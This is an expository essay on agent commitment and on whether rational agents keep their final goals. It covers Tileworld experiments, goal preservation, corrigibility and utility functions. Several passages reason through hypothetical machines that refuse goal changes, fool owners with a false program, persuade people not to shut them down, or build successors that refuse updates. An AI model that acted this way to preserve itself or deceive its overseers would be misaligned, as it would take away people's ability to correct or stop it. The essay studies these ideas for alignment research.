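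Five games is a small sample, and an agent with only one kind of task has little to think about. Martha Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment in a richer Tileworld. Agents had to keep themselves fueled and could also stockpile tiles. They earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. The experiment compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

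Agents with stronger commitment generally did better. The most committed agent scored significantly higher than the least committed one at nine of the 11 rates of change, though the differences were not enormous. The exceptions were the slowest world, where scores varied too much from trial to trial to show a clear difference, and the fastest, where both agents missed nearly every opportunity.

The advantage of commitment grew as the world sped up, peaked, and then shrank, but it never became a disadvantage. Pollack explains the rise by the time that thinking takes. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. In a faster world, each pause to think does more harm. The advantage shrinks later because most tasks vanish before the agent can finish them. It then has to do well on the few it can complete, so missing a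 good opportunity matters more.

### Working out when to reconsider

The agents in these experiments had a fixed level of commitment, which the designers chose in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide as it goes along. Their agent treats deliberation as one more action and estimates whether it is worth more than the next step of the current plan. In the Tileworld, this becomes a simple rule. The agent carries on if:

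distance to its target < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

The average is over every square in the grid, and the new holes are those that have probably appeared since the agent last deliberated. Suppose the average distance is 12 and the agent estimates that two new holes have appeared. The right-hand side is then 6, so the agent carries on if its target is four steps away but reconsiders if it is nine steps away. If it estimates four new holes, the right-hand side falls to 3, and the agent reconsiders at either distance.

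Schut and Wooldridge tested an adaptive agent, which used the rule, against a bold agent and a cautious one on a 20-by-20 grid. When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one until the world took about 28 steps for each step the agent took, after which the cautious agent did better. The adaptive agent beat both at every speed. When making each plan took as long as four steps, the adaptive agent was only about as effective as the bold one, but it made far fewer moves.

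The adaptive agent reconsidered more often as the world changed faster. It also reconsidered more often as planning became slower, even though slow planning makes each reconsideration take longer. Schut and Wooldridge attribute this to more changes happening while the agent is making a plan, so the plan goes out of date sooner.

Their bold agent never replanned in the middle of a route, even if its target had vanished. They did not test their rule against the strongest agent in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, which was also bold but dropped targets that had vanished. The comparison therefore shows that a flexible agent can beat two rigid ones, but not how much a calculated policy adds to simply checking whether the target still exists. The researchers also told the agent how fast the world was changing, which it would have to learn for itself in a more realistic setting.

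Cariani objects that the rule takes no account of how many points each hole is worth. He also doubts that any rule this specific could work for other tasks. On the other hand, an agent that worked out the full value of each new option would be doing the deliberation it wanted to avoid. He proposes that an agent reconsider when a new option is much better in at least one respect that it can check almost for free:

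dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ measures one feature that makes an option desirable, such as points or closeness, and τᵢ is the threshold for that feature. Suppose an agent with a points threshold of 3 is heading for a hole worth 3 points. A new hole worth 7 points makes the agent reconsider, although it may then decide that the new hole is too far away.

This test takes little computation and applies to many kinds of task, but an agent that uses it can overlook a better option. If the threshold for distance is four steps, the agent will ignore a hole worth 5 points that is three steps closer than its target. The new hole is closer and worth more, but neither difference is large enough to reach its threshold. With lower thresholds, the agent would notice the hole but would also have more false alarms. Cariani has not yet tested the proposal in simulations.

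### How much commitment is worth

Researchers long compared commitment strategies only with one another, without knowing how far any of them fell short of the best possible behavior. Simari and Parsons, in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to find out. They wanted to compute the best policy for the Tileworld, which would fix the best move for every position of the agent and every arrangement of holes. On a grid of n by n squares, the number of such situations is:

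n² × 2^(n²)

A three-by-three grid has 4,608 situations, a five-by-five grid has more than 800 million, and a ten-by-ten grid has about 10³². Simari and Parsons could compute the best policy directly only for grids up to about four by four.

On larger grids, the rival policies ignored some of the information. On a grid of seven by seven, a policy that considered only the three nearest holes beat the belief-desire-intention agent, even when replanning took that agent no time. On a grid of 20 by 20, the belief-desire-intention agent did far better in slowly changing worlds and was never worse. But one rival policy saw only three squares in each direction and the other considered only three holes, so the comparison was unequal. The result shows that commitment works well where the best policy is unavailable, but it is weaker evidence that commitment itself caused the advantage.

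In the Tileworld, an agent with a complete policy does not need commitment, because it has worked out every response in advance and can change direction at any step without stopping to think. Commitment is useful to an agent that has no such policy and thinks slowly compared with how fast its world changes. A more capable agent that thinks faster could reconsider more often in the same world. However, most real situations are much harder to prepare for than a ten-by-ten grid, so even a very capable agent would have to treat many choices as settled.

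Bratman also argues that people need stable intentions to coordinate with one another. If a man has promised to meet a friend at the station, she will plan her afternoon around it. Even if he can think quickly enough to reconsider every minute without any disadvantage to himself, she can't rely on him if he keeps changing his mind. The Tileworld experiments could not measure this benefit, because each agent was alone.

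The experiments are good evidence for keeping a sub-goal through minor changes and dropping it as soon as it becomes impossible. They did not test whether an agent should keep its final goals, because every agent in the Tileworld had the same final goal throughout, which was to score points.

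## Must a rational agent keep its final goals?

The agents in the Tileworld could not change their goal of scoring points. A more capable agent might be able to rewrite its own program, or let someone else rewrite it, and would then have to decide whether to keep its current goals. Bostrom lists goal preservation among the sub-goals that almost any intelligent agent would share. Much of the fear about advanced AI depends on this claim, because giving a machine the wrong goal would matter much less if the machine let people correct it.

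### Gandhi and the pill

The standard argument starts with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does and expects that he would commit murders if he took it, so he refuses. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, applies the same reasoning to the paperclip machine.

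Suppose the machine has ten days to work and makes 10 boxes of paperclips a day. A programmer offers to change its program so that it wants staples instead, which it could make at 50 boxes a day. If it refuses, there will be 100 boxes of paperclips. If it accepts, there will be 500 boxes of staples and no paperclips. Its later self would count the staples as a great success, but the machine has to choose now, when it gives staples no value, so it compares 100 boxes of paperclips with none and refuses.

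If the programmer also handed over 120 boxes of paperclips, accepting would be worth 120 to the machine and refusing 100, so it would accept and never care about paperclips again. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can foresee will alter that function. Such an agent refuses the changes that it expects to lower its utility, as judged by its present function, and these are probably most changes.

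The argument also assumes that the agent cares about the future and judges it by today's goal. Suppose two levers each produce 10 boxes today, but one of them also makes the machine want staples from tomorrow. A machine that cared only about today's output would have no reason to prefer either lever. A machine that looks further ahead can add up its utility in two ways:

| What the machine adds up | If it refuses | If it accepts |
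|---|---|---|
| Σ U₀(sₜ), each day judged by today's goal | 100 | 0 |
| Σ Uₜ(sₜ), each day judged by that day's goal | 100 | 500 |

Here sₜ is what happens on day t, U₀ is the machine's present utility function, and Uₜ is the one it will have on day t. A machine that judges each day by that day's goal would take the staples. It would do better still to adopt a goal it could satisfy without effort, such as wanting the sun to rise. So an agent that looks ahead will guard its goals only if it judges the future by what it wants now.

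### When changing a goal pays

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal can have reason to change that goal. One reason Bostrom gives is that others may be able to see what the agent wants. Suppose the paperclip machine's owners have read its program, and there is a 90 per cent chance that they will switch it off before it makes anything. It then expects to make 10 boxes. Promising to look after the owners would not reassure them, because they know that a machine that cares only about paperclips would break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its utility function to give weight to their welfare and lets them check the result. They leave it on, it spends a fifth of its time on their needs, and it makes 80 boxes.

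The change was clearly worth making by the machine's old goal. But if the machine could have fooled its owners with a false copy of its program, it would have made all 100 boxes. So an agent has this reason to change its goals only if others can check them fairly well. Bostrom suggests that agents that can change their goals openly could enforce deals by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake.

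Other people may also care directly about what an agent wants. For example, a son might try to adopt his mother's faith to please her, or try to lose it to annoy her. An agent can also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone who is moved by compassion.

Bostrom's remaining exception concerns the resources needed to store a goal. Suppose part of the machine's utility function covers paperclips made of gold, and storing that part reduces the machine's output by 2 boxes. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine will ever have gold, in which case the stored part would improve the result by the equivalent of 500 boxes. Storing it therefore gains half a box on average, less than the 2 boxes lost, so the machine should delete it.

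People change their final goals more casually than this. Bostrom thinks that is often because they don't know exactly what their goals are. When someone learns that she never really cared about money, only her belief about her goal has changed. But sometimes people change the goals themselves. A man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, predicting that he will come to value this child for its own sake. He may already want to become a person who cares about someone else in that way, or he may want to be a father and accept the new goal as part of it.

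An agent with several final goals may want to lose one. A man may enjoy smoking for its own sake and also want to see his grandchildren grow up, and he might gladly take a pill that removed the enjoyment. Thorstad points out that survival may help with one of an agent's goals but not with all of them together, and the same applies to keeping a goal.

### The timing problem

In all these cases, the agent changes a goal because its present goals favor the change. A more radical objection is that a rational agent can change its goals without such a reason. Southan, Ward and Semler accept in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that abandoning the goal is irrational.

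In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. She paints all Monday and doesn't press the button. On Tuesday she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half painted. Their argument that she has made no mistake runs roughly as follows:

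1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. On Monday, Marian has the goal, and she does the painting that it requires of her that day.
3. On Tuesday, she doesn't paint, but the blue wall is no longer her goal, so nothing requires her to paint.
4. There is no other time at which she could have failed to take a required means to a goal she had.

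So Marian was never instrumentally irrational. Even on the stricter reading of Kant's rule about means, she does not seem to have been irrational on Tuesday, since by then she no longer had the end.

Southan and colleagues argue that saying she should have kept the goal because a blue wall is worth having appeals to a different kind of rationality. They use "means-rationality" for adopting suitable means to an end and "ends-rationality" for choosing ends on the basis of reasons. Those who believe in convergent instrumental goals can appeal only to means-rationality. Bostrom, for example, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, so he can't assume that a capable agent keeps its goal because the goal is a good one. An agent that chose its ends for good reasons might just as well decide that making paperclips was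 pointless and stop.

This may partly explain the appeal of the Gandhi story. His refusal seems obviously right partly because murder is wrong, and a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips has no comparable reason to refuse. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan compares an altruist, an egoist and an AI whose final goal is to destroy buildings. If someone claimed that the altruist and the egoist should both protect their goals, he would want to know why, and he doubts he would accept the answer.

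### Is letting a goal go an act like any other?

Critics answer that Marian did go wrong on Monday, when she chose not to press the button even though she still wanted the wall to be blue. She knew she would finish the wall only if she kept that goal, so keeping it was a necessary means. If she had thrown away her only tin of paint on Monday night, nobody would call that rational just because the wall didn't go unfinished until Tuesday.

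Southan and colleagues agree that Marian would be irrational to throw away the paint, because an agent is normally irrational if it makes sure that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away the paint, she will fail on Tuesday at something she still wants, but if she loses the goal, she will never have the goal and have failed to achieve it at the same time.

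This answer is weak because the rule is about taking the means to a goal, and Marian can break it before anything has failed. The mistake is easier to see in terms of expected utility. If on Monday she values a blue wall at 1 and a half-painted one at 0, then pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. Standard decision theory makes no exception for acts that change what the agent will want.

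The timing problem does apply to some goals, however. Suppose a woman wants to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She drops this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Dropping the goal led to a failure if the goal was never to refuse cake, but not if it was never to refuse cake while she wants it. Most appetites seem to be of the second kind, since hardly anyone would mind waking up without a taste for cake. But a father who wants his daughter to be well in ten years wants this even if he has stopped caring by then, and he would be horrified to learn that he was going to stop.

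So the answer depends largely on what the agent's goal is about. An agent has an instrumental reason to keep a goal about the state of the world, but not to keep one that is only about getting what it wants at the time. The paperclip machine in the standard argument has a goal about the world, so the critics are right about that machine.

Marian may have been irrational even if nobody can name the moment when she went wrong. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. For example, a writer who puts off her book every day loses almost nothing by any one delay, but after ten years she has no book. The comparison with Marian is imperfect, because the writer wants to finish the book throughout the ten years, while Marian stops wanting the blue wall halfway through.

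Another reply is that having a goal partly means being disposed to stop anything that would prevent its achievement, including the loss of the goal itself. If an employee tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report but that she wouldn't mind losing all interest in it tonight, he may doubt that she has the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related suggestion, that intending or desiring something at all partly involves some tendency to take suitable means to it.

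Southan keeps to the usual, broader definition of a final goal, so whether an agent also protects the goal is a separate question. This seems right for simple agents, since a dog can chase a ball for its own sake without any view on whether it should want balls tomorrow. But the reply is somewhat convincing for an agent that understands exactly what losing a goal would lead to. If such an agent doesn't mind the result, it is hard to see in what sense it cared about the result before.

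### Where would a fixed goal come from?

The standard argument explains why an agent that already judges the future by one fixed goal would keep that goal, but not why we should expect such an agent to exist. People are much more capable than other apes, yet their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. They use the same reasoning and planning skills for one project after another, and those skills don't seem to require a single permanent goal.

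Those who expect fixed goals reply that changing goals tend to become stable in a capable agent. Suppose a man wants to save money by day and to gamble by night. By day he locks his savings away, and by night he pays a locksmith to get them out. Each side of him wants the other to stop interfering, so each has a reason to make its own goal permanent. If neither can win, both might still prefer a lasting agreement, such as a fixed gambling allowance, to paying the locksmith forever. On this view, an agent whose goals change will tend to stabilize them once it can see that the changes are wasteful and has the power to do something about them.

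However, this reply assumes that the man's goals concern the same money and that each side cares about what happens while the other is in charge. Goals that apply to different situations may never conflict. An agent may also need new goals when its old ones give it no guidance. Someone who has learned not to steal and to be kind may find that these values don't tell her which charity to support. Her existing values might then lead her to adopt a more general moral principle, which she would restrict or reject where it conflicts with them.

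Designers could also build an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. If its final goal is to do what people want, and it learns that they want tea rather than coffee, it will change what it does without resisting, and its final goal will stay the same. Such an agent might strongly resist a change to that final goal, but not correction about what people want.

Training may still produce agents that protect particular goals from change. People protect many of their values, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that protect none. Southan finds this argument plausible, but he says that he and his colleagues attacked a different one, which claims that instrumental rationality on its own gives us grounds to expect goal preservation. The argument from training assumes that a superintelligent machine will be somewhat like people or today's systems, whereas Bostrom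 and Omohundro wanted a conclusion that would also hold for a completely alien mind.

### Irrational, unlikely or impossible to cause

An agent may be quite likely to change its final goal even if doing so is irrational. Arbital separates wanting stable preferences from managing to keep them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips may understand that it should preserve that goal but not know which changes to its program would preserve it. If it redesigns itself to plan faster, it may accidentally lose its interest in paperclips. It could avoid this by leaving its program alone, but then it would give up the benefits of improving itself.

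An agent may also keep its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to. Gallow found that randomly drawn agents tend to keep their desires, which makes goal change less likely but not irrational. If a programmer has locked the goal into the code, the agent will keep it no matter how well it reasons.

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still be unable to prevent others from changing it. Someone could slip the pill into Gandhi's tea. Similarly, developers can retrain a machine or edit its program if it can't stop them. The argument for goal preservation gives developers a reason to expect a capable machine to resist, but it doesn't show that the machine would succeed.

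Designers can also try to remove the machine's reason to resist. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make 100 boxes if it refuses a new goal. Designers could have it value accepting the goal at 100 boxes too, so that it would lose nothing by letting them make the change. If they set the value at 150, the machine would gain from the change, and might alter its own goal or trick people into altering it.

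*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for this second danger, which it calls goal tampering. The test caps the value of a changed goal at what the agent would get by keeping the old one, then checks whether the agent's best actions stay the same. Here the cap lowers the figure of 150 to 100, so the machine no longer has a reason to seek the change. Its best actions are different under the cap, which means the original figure encouraged tampering.

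A stricter condition applies to what the agent does before any update arrives. Suppose the owners may send the machine a new goal at noon through a particular terminal. *Corrigibility Transformation* calls the machine's goal interruptible if the machine accepts updates and the possibility of an interruption never changes which actions are best. With such a goal, the machine would not block the terminal in the morning or rush to use up all the wire.

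The machine could meet these conditions and still build a second machine that aimed to make paperclips and refused every update. *Corrigibility Transformation* therefore calls a goal recursively corrigible only if an agent with that goal accepts updates and any agents the goal gives it reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

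## Could an agent have only instrumental goals?

A machine that resists a change to its final goal does so because it judges the change by that goal. It gives up sub-goals much more easily, as the chocolate lover did when he put his keys back. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who research AI alignment, think this difference points to a safer kind of agent. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), they argue that sub-goals come with limits that final goals lack, then ask whether an agent could do without a final goal altogether.

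### The cake and the restaurant

They imagine a cook whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has no cocoa, so she has to go out for some. During this errand, she cares about the oven, eggs and milk because she will need them when she gets home.

Suppose the cook is carrying the eggs in a bag. If she runs, she has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the shop before it closes and a 20 per cent chance of breaking the eggs. If she walks, the eggs are safe and her chance of getting cocoa is 90 per cent. An agent that cared only about cocoa would run. But the cook needs both eggs and cocoa, and running gives her only a 76 per cent chance of having both (0.95 × 0.8), so she walks, even without a rule about protecting the eggs.

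The cook faces more limits in a restaurant. Her final goal is now the restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a cake. She doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that might be useful. Other cooks are busy with their own dishes, so if she moves the eggs, she has to leave them where the others will look or tell the others where the eggs are.

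She also treats things that are useful for many goals differently. Someone who cared only about one cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, but the restaurant's cook leaves them free for her colleagues, and wipes down a counter when she is the best person to do it. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior looks a lot like corrigibility, which roughly means that an agent doesn't work against people who try to correct it or switch it off.

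They are right that sub-goals of one aim restrain each other, but their contrast with final goals depends largely on the example. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes final value as independent of what happens later, so the cook can forget about the oven once the cake exists. But if she also wanted a working kitchen for its own sake, she would look after the oven even while pursuing a final goal. And in the first example, taking the finished cake out of the oven is a sub-goal, yet she could wreck the oven doing it. She is careful when she has something else to lose, whether or not the goal she is working on is instrumental.

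Restraint has exceptions even inside the restaurant. If the head chef closes it for a month to enlarge the dining room, none of the other cooks can make anything, but the closure may still be good for the restaurant. The final goal therefore determines which sub-goals have to be set aside.

An agent can also forget what a sub-goal is for. A man who wants to look smart tonight might dry his wet wool sweater on the highest heat and shrink it until it is too small to wear. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* (2026) considers a mind that hands its sub-goals to separate processes. Suppose the mind wants caffeine and starts a process to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken, so the mind settles for tea. If the coffee process plans like an independent agent, it will keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop and may sabotage the tea. According to the essay, minds will probably develop ways to control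 such processes, such as the power to shut them down, or will choose processes that value cooperation. If that is right, a separate process does not become restrained just because its goal serves another agent's goal.

### Beyond the restaurant

Wentworth and Lorell admit that the cook might be happy to ruin a taxi driver in another city. The calculation about the eggs shows why, since knocking over a stranger while running to the shop would not change her chances of baking the cake.

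Max Harms, who studies corrigibility, objects that the other cooks in the story already share her aim. Any two agents that know they want the same thing have reason to coordinate and keep each other informed, so he doesn't think instrumental goals are needed to explain the cooks' cooperation. He also notes that the story leaves out the restaurant's owner, who would steer the cooks towards that aim. Harms agrees that an agent will want its own parts to be correctable, much as a person wants limbs that obey. He thinks the hard question is whether people can build an AI that still behaves like a limb once it is far more powerful than they are.

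Wentworth and Lorell hope that convergent instrumental goals can extend the cook's restraint to strangers. Suppose clean plates, counter space and money are the only things in the restaurant that help with most goals. A cook who avoids making these harder to get will rarely obstruct anyone, even if she doesn't know what they want. An agent that avoided making widely useful sub-goals harder to achieve anywhere in the world would seldom get in people's way.

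This leads to their bolder proposal to drop the final goal. They argue that a capable mind has to handle sub-goals anyway, and they question why it should have a different kind of goal at the top. An agent without a final goal would try not to obstruct widely useful sub-goals and would make its behavior easy for others to predict and ask about.

Harms predicts that an agent with only widely useful sub-goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. He asks whether people could spend the money in its pocket, and why it wouldn't learn to guard its resources from them. The reply is that he leaves out the agent's limits, since it would build batteries only where doing so didn't interfere with other agents' plans, and it would leave the batteries where others could easily use them.

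That answers the prediction, but only if the limits cover the right plans. A clean counter is useful to cooks and bad for cockroaches, but cooks don't take the cockroaches' interests into account. Someone who plays loud dance music at night in a wood with no other people disturbs nobody if only people count, but disturbs many sleeping birds and squirrels if animals count too. Designers would have to decide whose plans matter, and that decision would partly serve as a final goal. It might still be easier than specifying the best possible future, because a rough answer could be good enough.

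Limits also don't give an agent anything to do. It could obey nearly all of them by doing nothing, while almost any useful act gets in someone's way a little. For example, a cook who uses the last eggs makes every other egg dish harder to make. Harms suspects that strict limits would either paralyze an agent or leave loopholes for it to exploit. He would rather have it stop and ask the person in charge when an action looks unusually hard to reverse, but the proposed agent might not have anyone in charge.

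Prices would be more flexible than strict limits. The agent could charge each plan for what it takes away from other plans, and go ahead only if:

gain from the plan > Σ pᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the amount of resource i that the plan uses, and pᵢ is what one more unit of it would be worth to everything else the agent is doing. If another kilo of flour is worth 3 to the rest of the kitchen, a cake that needs 2 kilos has to be worth more than 6 to be worth baking. When resources can be divided finely and each extra unit helps no more than the last, there are prices that support the best overall plan. Such prices may not exist for things that are worth more to each person when more people have them, such as membership of a social network.

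But how much flour is worth depends on what the restaurant is trying to achieve, and the taxi driver's losses count for nothing if the restaurant doesn't need him. An agent with no final goal would need some other way to decide how much to value such things. Defenders of the idea hope that a wide range of final goals would lead to roughly the same valuations, or at least to the same rules about who may use what. Nobody has shown this. Wentworth and Lorell propose a research program in which theorists would work out the limits on sub-goals in several kinds of problem and look for a common pattern. They also suggest training a system to work on many tasks alongside copies of itself, to see whether it learns this kind of restraint.

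Even an agent that obstructed nobody's plans could change what people plan to do. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, classes the proposal as a way of limiting an AI's impact, and objects that it gives no way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. Both can have a large effect on a person's goals, and so can plain facts. An AI could also avoid being switched off by persuading people that they don't want to switch it off, which would leave no plan for it to obstruct. It is hard to separate honest advice from manipulation by saying that advice changes only people's sub-goals while manipulation changes their final goals. This needs a clear line between sub-goals and final goals, and a careful choice of true facts can also mislead a person.

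### When someone fights back

A cook with no enemies can leave the eggs in the fridge and tell everyone where they are. If a rival keeps stealing them, she will want to lock them up, keep her plans secret and buy more than she needs, all of which makes life harder for the other cooks.

Some critics therefore think the argument fails in policing and war, where every sub-goal has to withstand people who are trying to defeat it. A bomb that destroys an enemy's factory also destroys the houses around it, and even an immune system strains the body it protects when it fights an infection. A corrigible agent also has to accept that it will sometimes fail, because reaching its goals no matter what anyone did would require it to stop people from switching it off.

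A fighter's reasons to avoid side effects are only a partial answer, because they cover damage to things it needs, and the houses around the factory may belong to people it doesn't care about. A better answer is to use such agents where they have few opponents, for instance in research on making later AI systems safe. That would be valuable, but it means giving up the claim that the agents would be safe everywhere, and someone may still have to enforce rules to put the results into practice.

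An overwhelmingly strong agent is also a problem. When nobody can hinder or help it, it will respect other people's plans only if it cares about them or its designers built in that restraint.

### Goals that go round in circles

We can draw an agent's goals as a graph, with a point for each goal and an arrow from each goal to whatever it serves. For example, an arrow runs from getting cocoa to baking the cake, and another from baking the cake to the restaurant's success. No arrow leaves a final goal. If an agent has only instrumental goals, at least one arrow leaves every point.

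A graph like this must contain a cycle if the number of goals is finite. Every goal has an arrow leading from it, so if an agent has 20 goals and you follow the arrows from any of them, within 20 steps you will return to a goal you have already visited. Some goals may lie outside the cycle and lead into it. An endless chain of new goals would avoid a cycle, but no real agent could store infinitely many goals individually.

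In the smallest cycle, the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. A man playing a video game kills monsters to gain experience, and wants experience so that he can kill more monsters. He probably also does this for the sake of something outside the cycle, perhaps the pleasure of getting better at something. Designers might be able to build a machine that has such a cycle but no goal outside it.

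The trouble is that a circle gives an agent no reason to start. Suppose each goal is worth 0.9 times as much as the goal it serves, because it helps only nine times out of ten:

V(A) = 0.9 × V(B)

V(B) = 0.9 × V(A)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(A) = 0.81 × V(A), which is true only if A, and therefore B, has no value. If each goal passed on its full value, the two would have equal value, but that value could be any number. In both cases, something outside the circle has to give the goals their value.

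An agent that acts from trained habit might go round the circle anyway, like the one in the maze that kept collecting useless keys. But if it pursued A and B forever, for the sake of nothing else, an observer could fairly call them its final goals. Widely useful sub-goals can form an obvious circle, since money buys machines and machines earn money. An agent built around that circle would be much like the one Harms is worried about.

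### Are final goals just hard to replace?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between final and instrumental goals is confused. He compares goals to genes. The genes that plants need to make chlorophyll hardly ever change, because they came early and later genes evolved to work with them, so replacing them now would break too much. One could treat them as the final goal of plant evolution and all the other genes as means of passing them on. This would give good predictions, because other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass them on, even though chlorophyll has no special status in evolution.

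Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few vague values and finds strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies become values themselves and lead to further strategies. On this view, a final goal is just a goal that is hard to replace because so many others depend on it. Bostrom's picture suggests an agent that first gathers galaxies and later turns them into whatever it wants, whereas Ngo's agent is also forming its values while it gathers resources.

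However, being hard to replace doesn't seem to be the same as being final. The voltage of a country's electricity supply is very hard to change because every appliance depends on it, but nobody wants that voltage for its own sake. Similarly, many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, although their income and daily routine depend on it. People also sometimes love a thing the first time they try it, before anything else in their lives depends on it.

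A better test is whether a desire changes when the person's beliefs do. A woman who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it isn't healthy, but she may want chocolate even when she has excellent reasons not to eat it. The test works well in clear cases, but many human goals are mixed. A writer may write partly to explain an idea and partly because she loves writing, and she might not know how much she would still want to write if nobody read her work.

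Another objection compares final goals to the founders of a company and instrumental goals to its employees. The founders hire people to help them, those people hire others, and managers dismiss staff who stop being useful. Eventually the employees have aims of their own and push the founders around. Goals may usually develop this way, but that doesn't mean the founders should welcome it. If they could keep the company true to its original purpose without any downside, they would surely do so. A very capable agent might be able to do this with its own goals, and would then have a much sharper division between final and instrumental goals than people do.

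Ngo allows that an agent could change itself in this way, and thinks describing such an agent is the main use of the distinction. But he doubts that an agent can create a new goal without giving it some standing of its own, just as a company can't hire people without letting them affect its culture. His critics reply that in small problems an agent can work out what to do directly from its goal, as the agent with the locked door did. They see no reason why larger problems should require new final goals. The experiments with keys and chests show that trained agents can acquire unintended goals, but they don't show that every way of building a capable agent must have this result.

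Ngo advises an agent with conflicting goals to make trades between them, looking for new compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each, without first deciding which of its original goals are final.

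## Does it matter whether an agent wants one thing or many?

An agent that makes trades between its goals, as Ngo advises, sounds much less alarming than one that cares only about paperclips. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that pessimists wrongly assume an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence with a hundred wants would produce the same results as one with a single want. Yudkowsky had described a machine with one want because that makes the mechanics easier to explain.

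The paperclip machine was meant as a teaching device. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, paperclips suited the purpose because they stir little emotion, unlike a cure for cancer, and nobody is likely to build such a machine. Many readers thought the story was about people giving a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he had in mind a machine that ended up with a goal that looks arbitrary to people, though its makers gave it a different one. The same thing could happen to a machine that ended up with several goals.

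### Adding wants together

A utility function can cover any number of wants. Yudkowsky's example begins like this:

U = 2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1000 × giant mechanical clocks + …

The agent can then rank every mixture of goods on a single scale, unless its wants are too inconsistent to combine. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, as the paperclip machine does. More energy would help it make more of everything on the list.

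How an agent combines its goals matters more than how many it has. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 and wants two goods, A and B. Each unit of A costs 1 and each unit of B costs 2.

| Utility function | Units of A | Units of B | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| √A + √B | about 67 | about 17 | 100 |
| min(A, 10) + min(B, 10) | 10 | 10 | 30 |

With the plain sum, each unit put into A adds 1 to the total and each unit put into B adds only half, so the agent puts everything into A and behaves as if it wanted one thing, even though it wants two. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a similar problem in practice. When designers add several laws for a machine into one objective, finding weights that make it obey them all is very hard, and one law tends to dominate.

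With square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, so the agent splits its money between the goods, as the student split her revision time between history and chemistry. It buys four times as much A as B, and it still spends the whole budget because another unit always adds some utility. Its highest possible utility is √(1.5 × budget), or about 12.2 with a budget of 100 and 122 with a budget of 10,000.

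Diminishing returns make an agent more cautious. Suppose each agent can stake its whole budget of 100 for a chance at 10,000. The agent that adds up the amounts of its goods should gamble if its chance of winning is above 1 per cent, and the agent that adds up their square roots should gamble only if it is above 10 per cent. The agent that needs just ten of each good has no reason to gamble.

In Yudkowsky's example the wants level off at different rates, so the want that gets the most may depend on how rich the agent is. Suppose an agent wants goods C and D, which both cost 1, and its utility function is:

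C/(C + 10) + D/(D + 1000)

Neither term can exceed 1. Ten units of C satisfy half of the first want, but it takes 1,000 units of D to satisfy half of the second. The agent therefore spends 91 per cent of a budget of 100 on C, but 90 per cent of a budget of 10,000 on D. Someone who had only seen it spend small budgets would badly misjudge how it would spend a large one.

### What happens to the other 70

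The agent that needs only 10 of each good has 70 left over. If it is certain that it has the goods, its utility function gives it no reason either to spend the rest or to leave it for anyone else.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss such agents in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but few people stockpile oxygen once they have enough to breathe. The same diver may also want to improve the world, and if that want never runs out, the diver will never be fully satisfied. If we add 0.001 × E to the third utility function in the table, where E is another good that costs 1, the agent will still buy ten of A and ten of B. It will then spend the remaining 70 on E, despite the tiny weight, because it has no other use for the money.

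So the number of wants matters somewhat. If each of a hundred wants independently had a 95 per cent chance of being satiable, there would be only about a 0.6 per cent chance that all of them were. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is hard or impossible to satisfy fully. But the wants may not be independent. For example, if designers managed to put a ceiling on every term, all hundred wants would be satiable.

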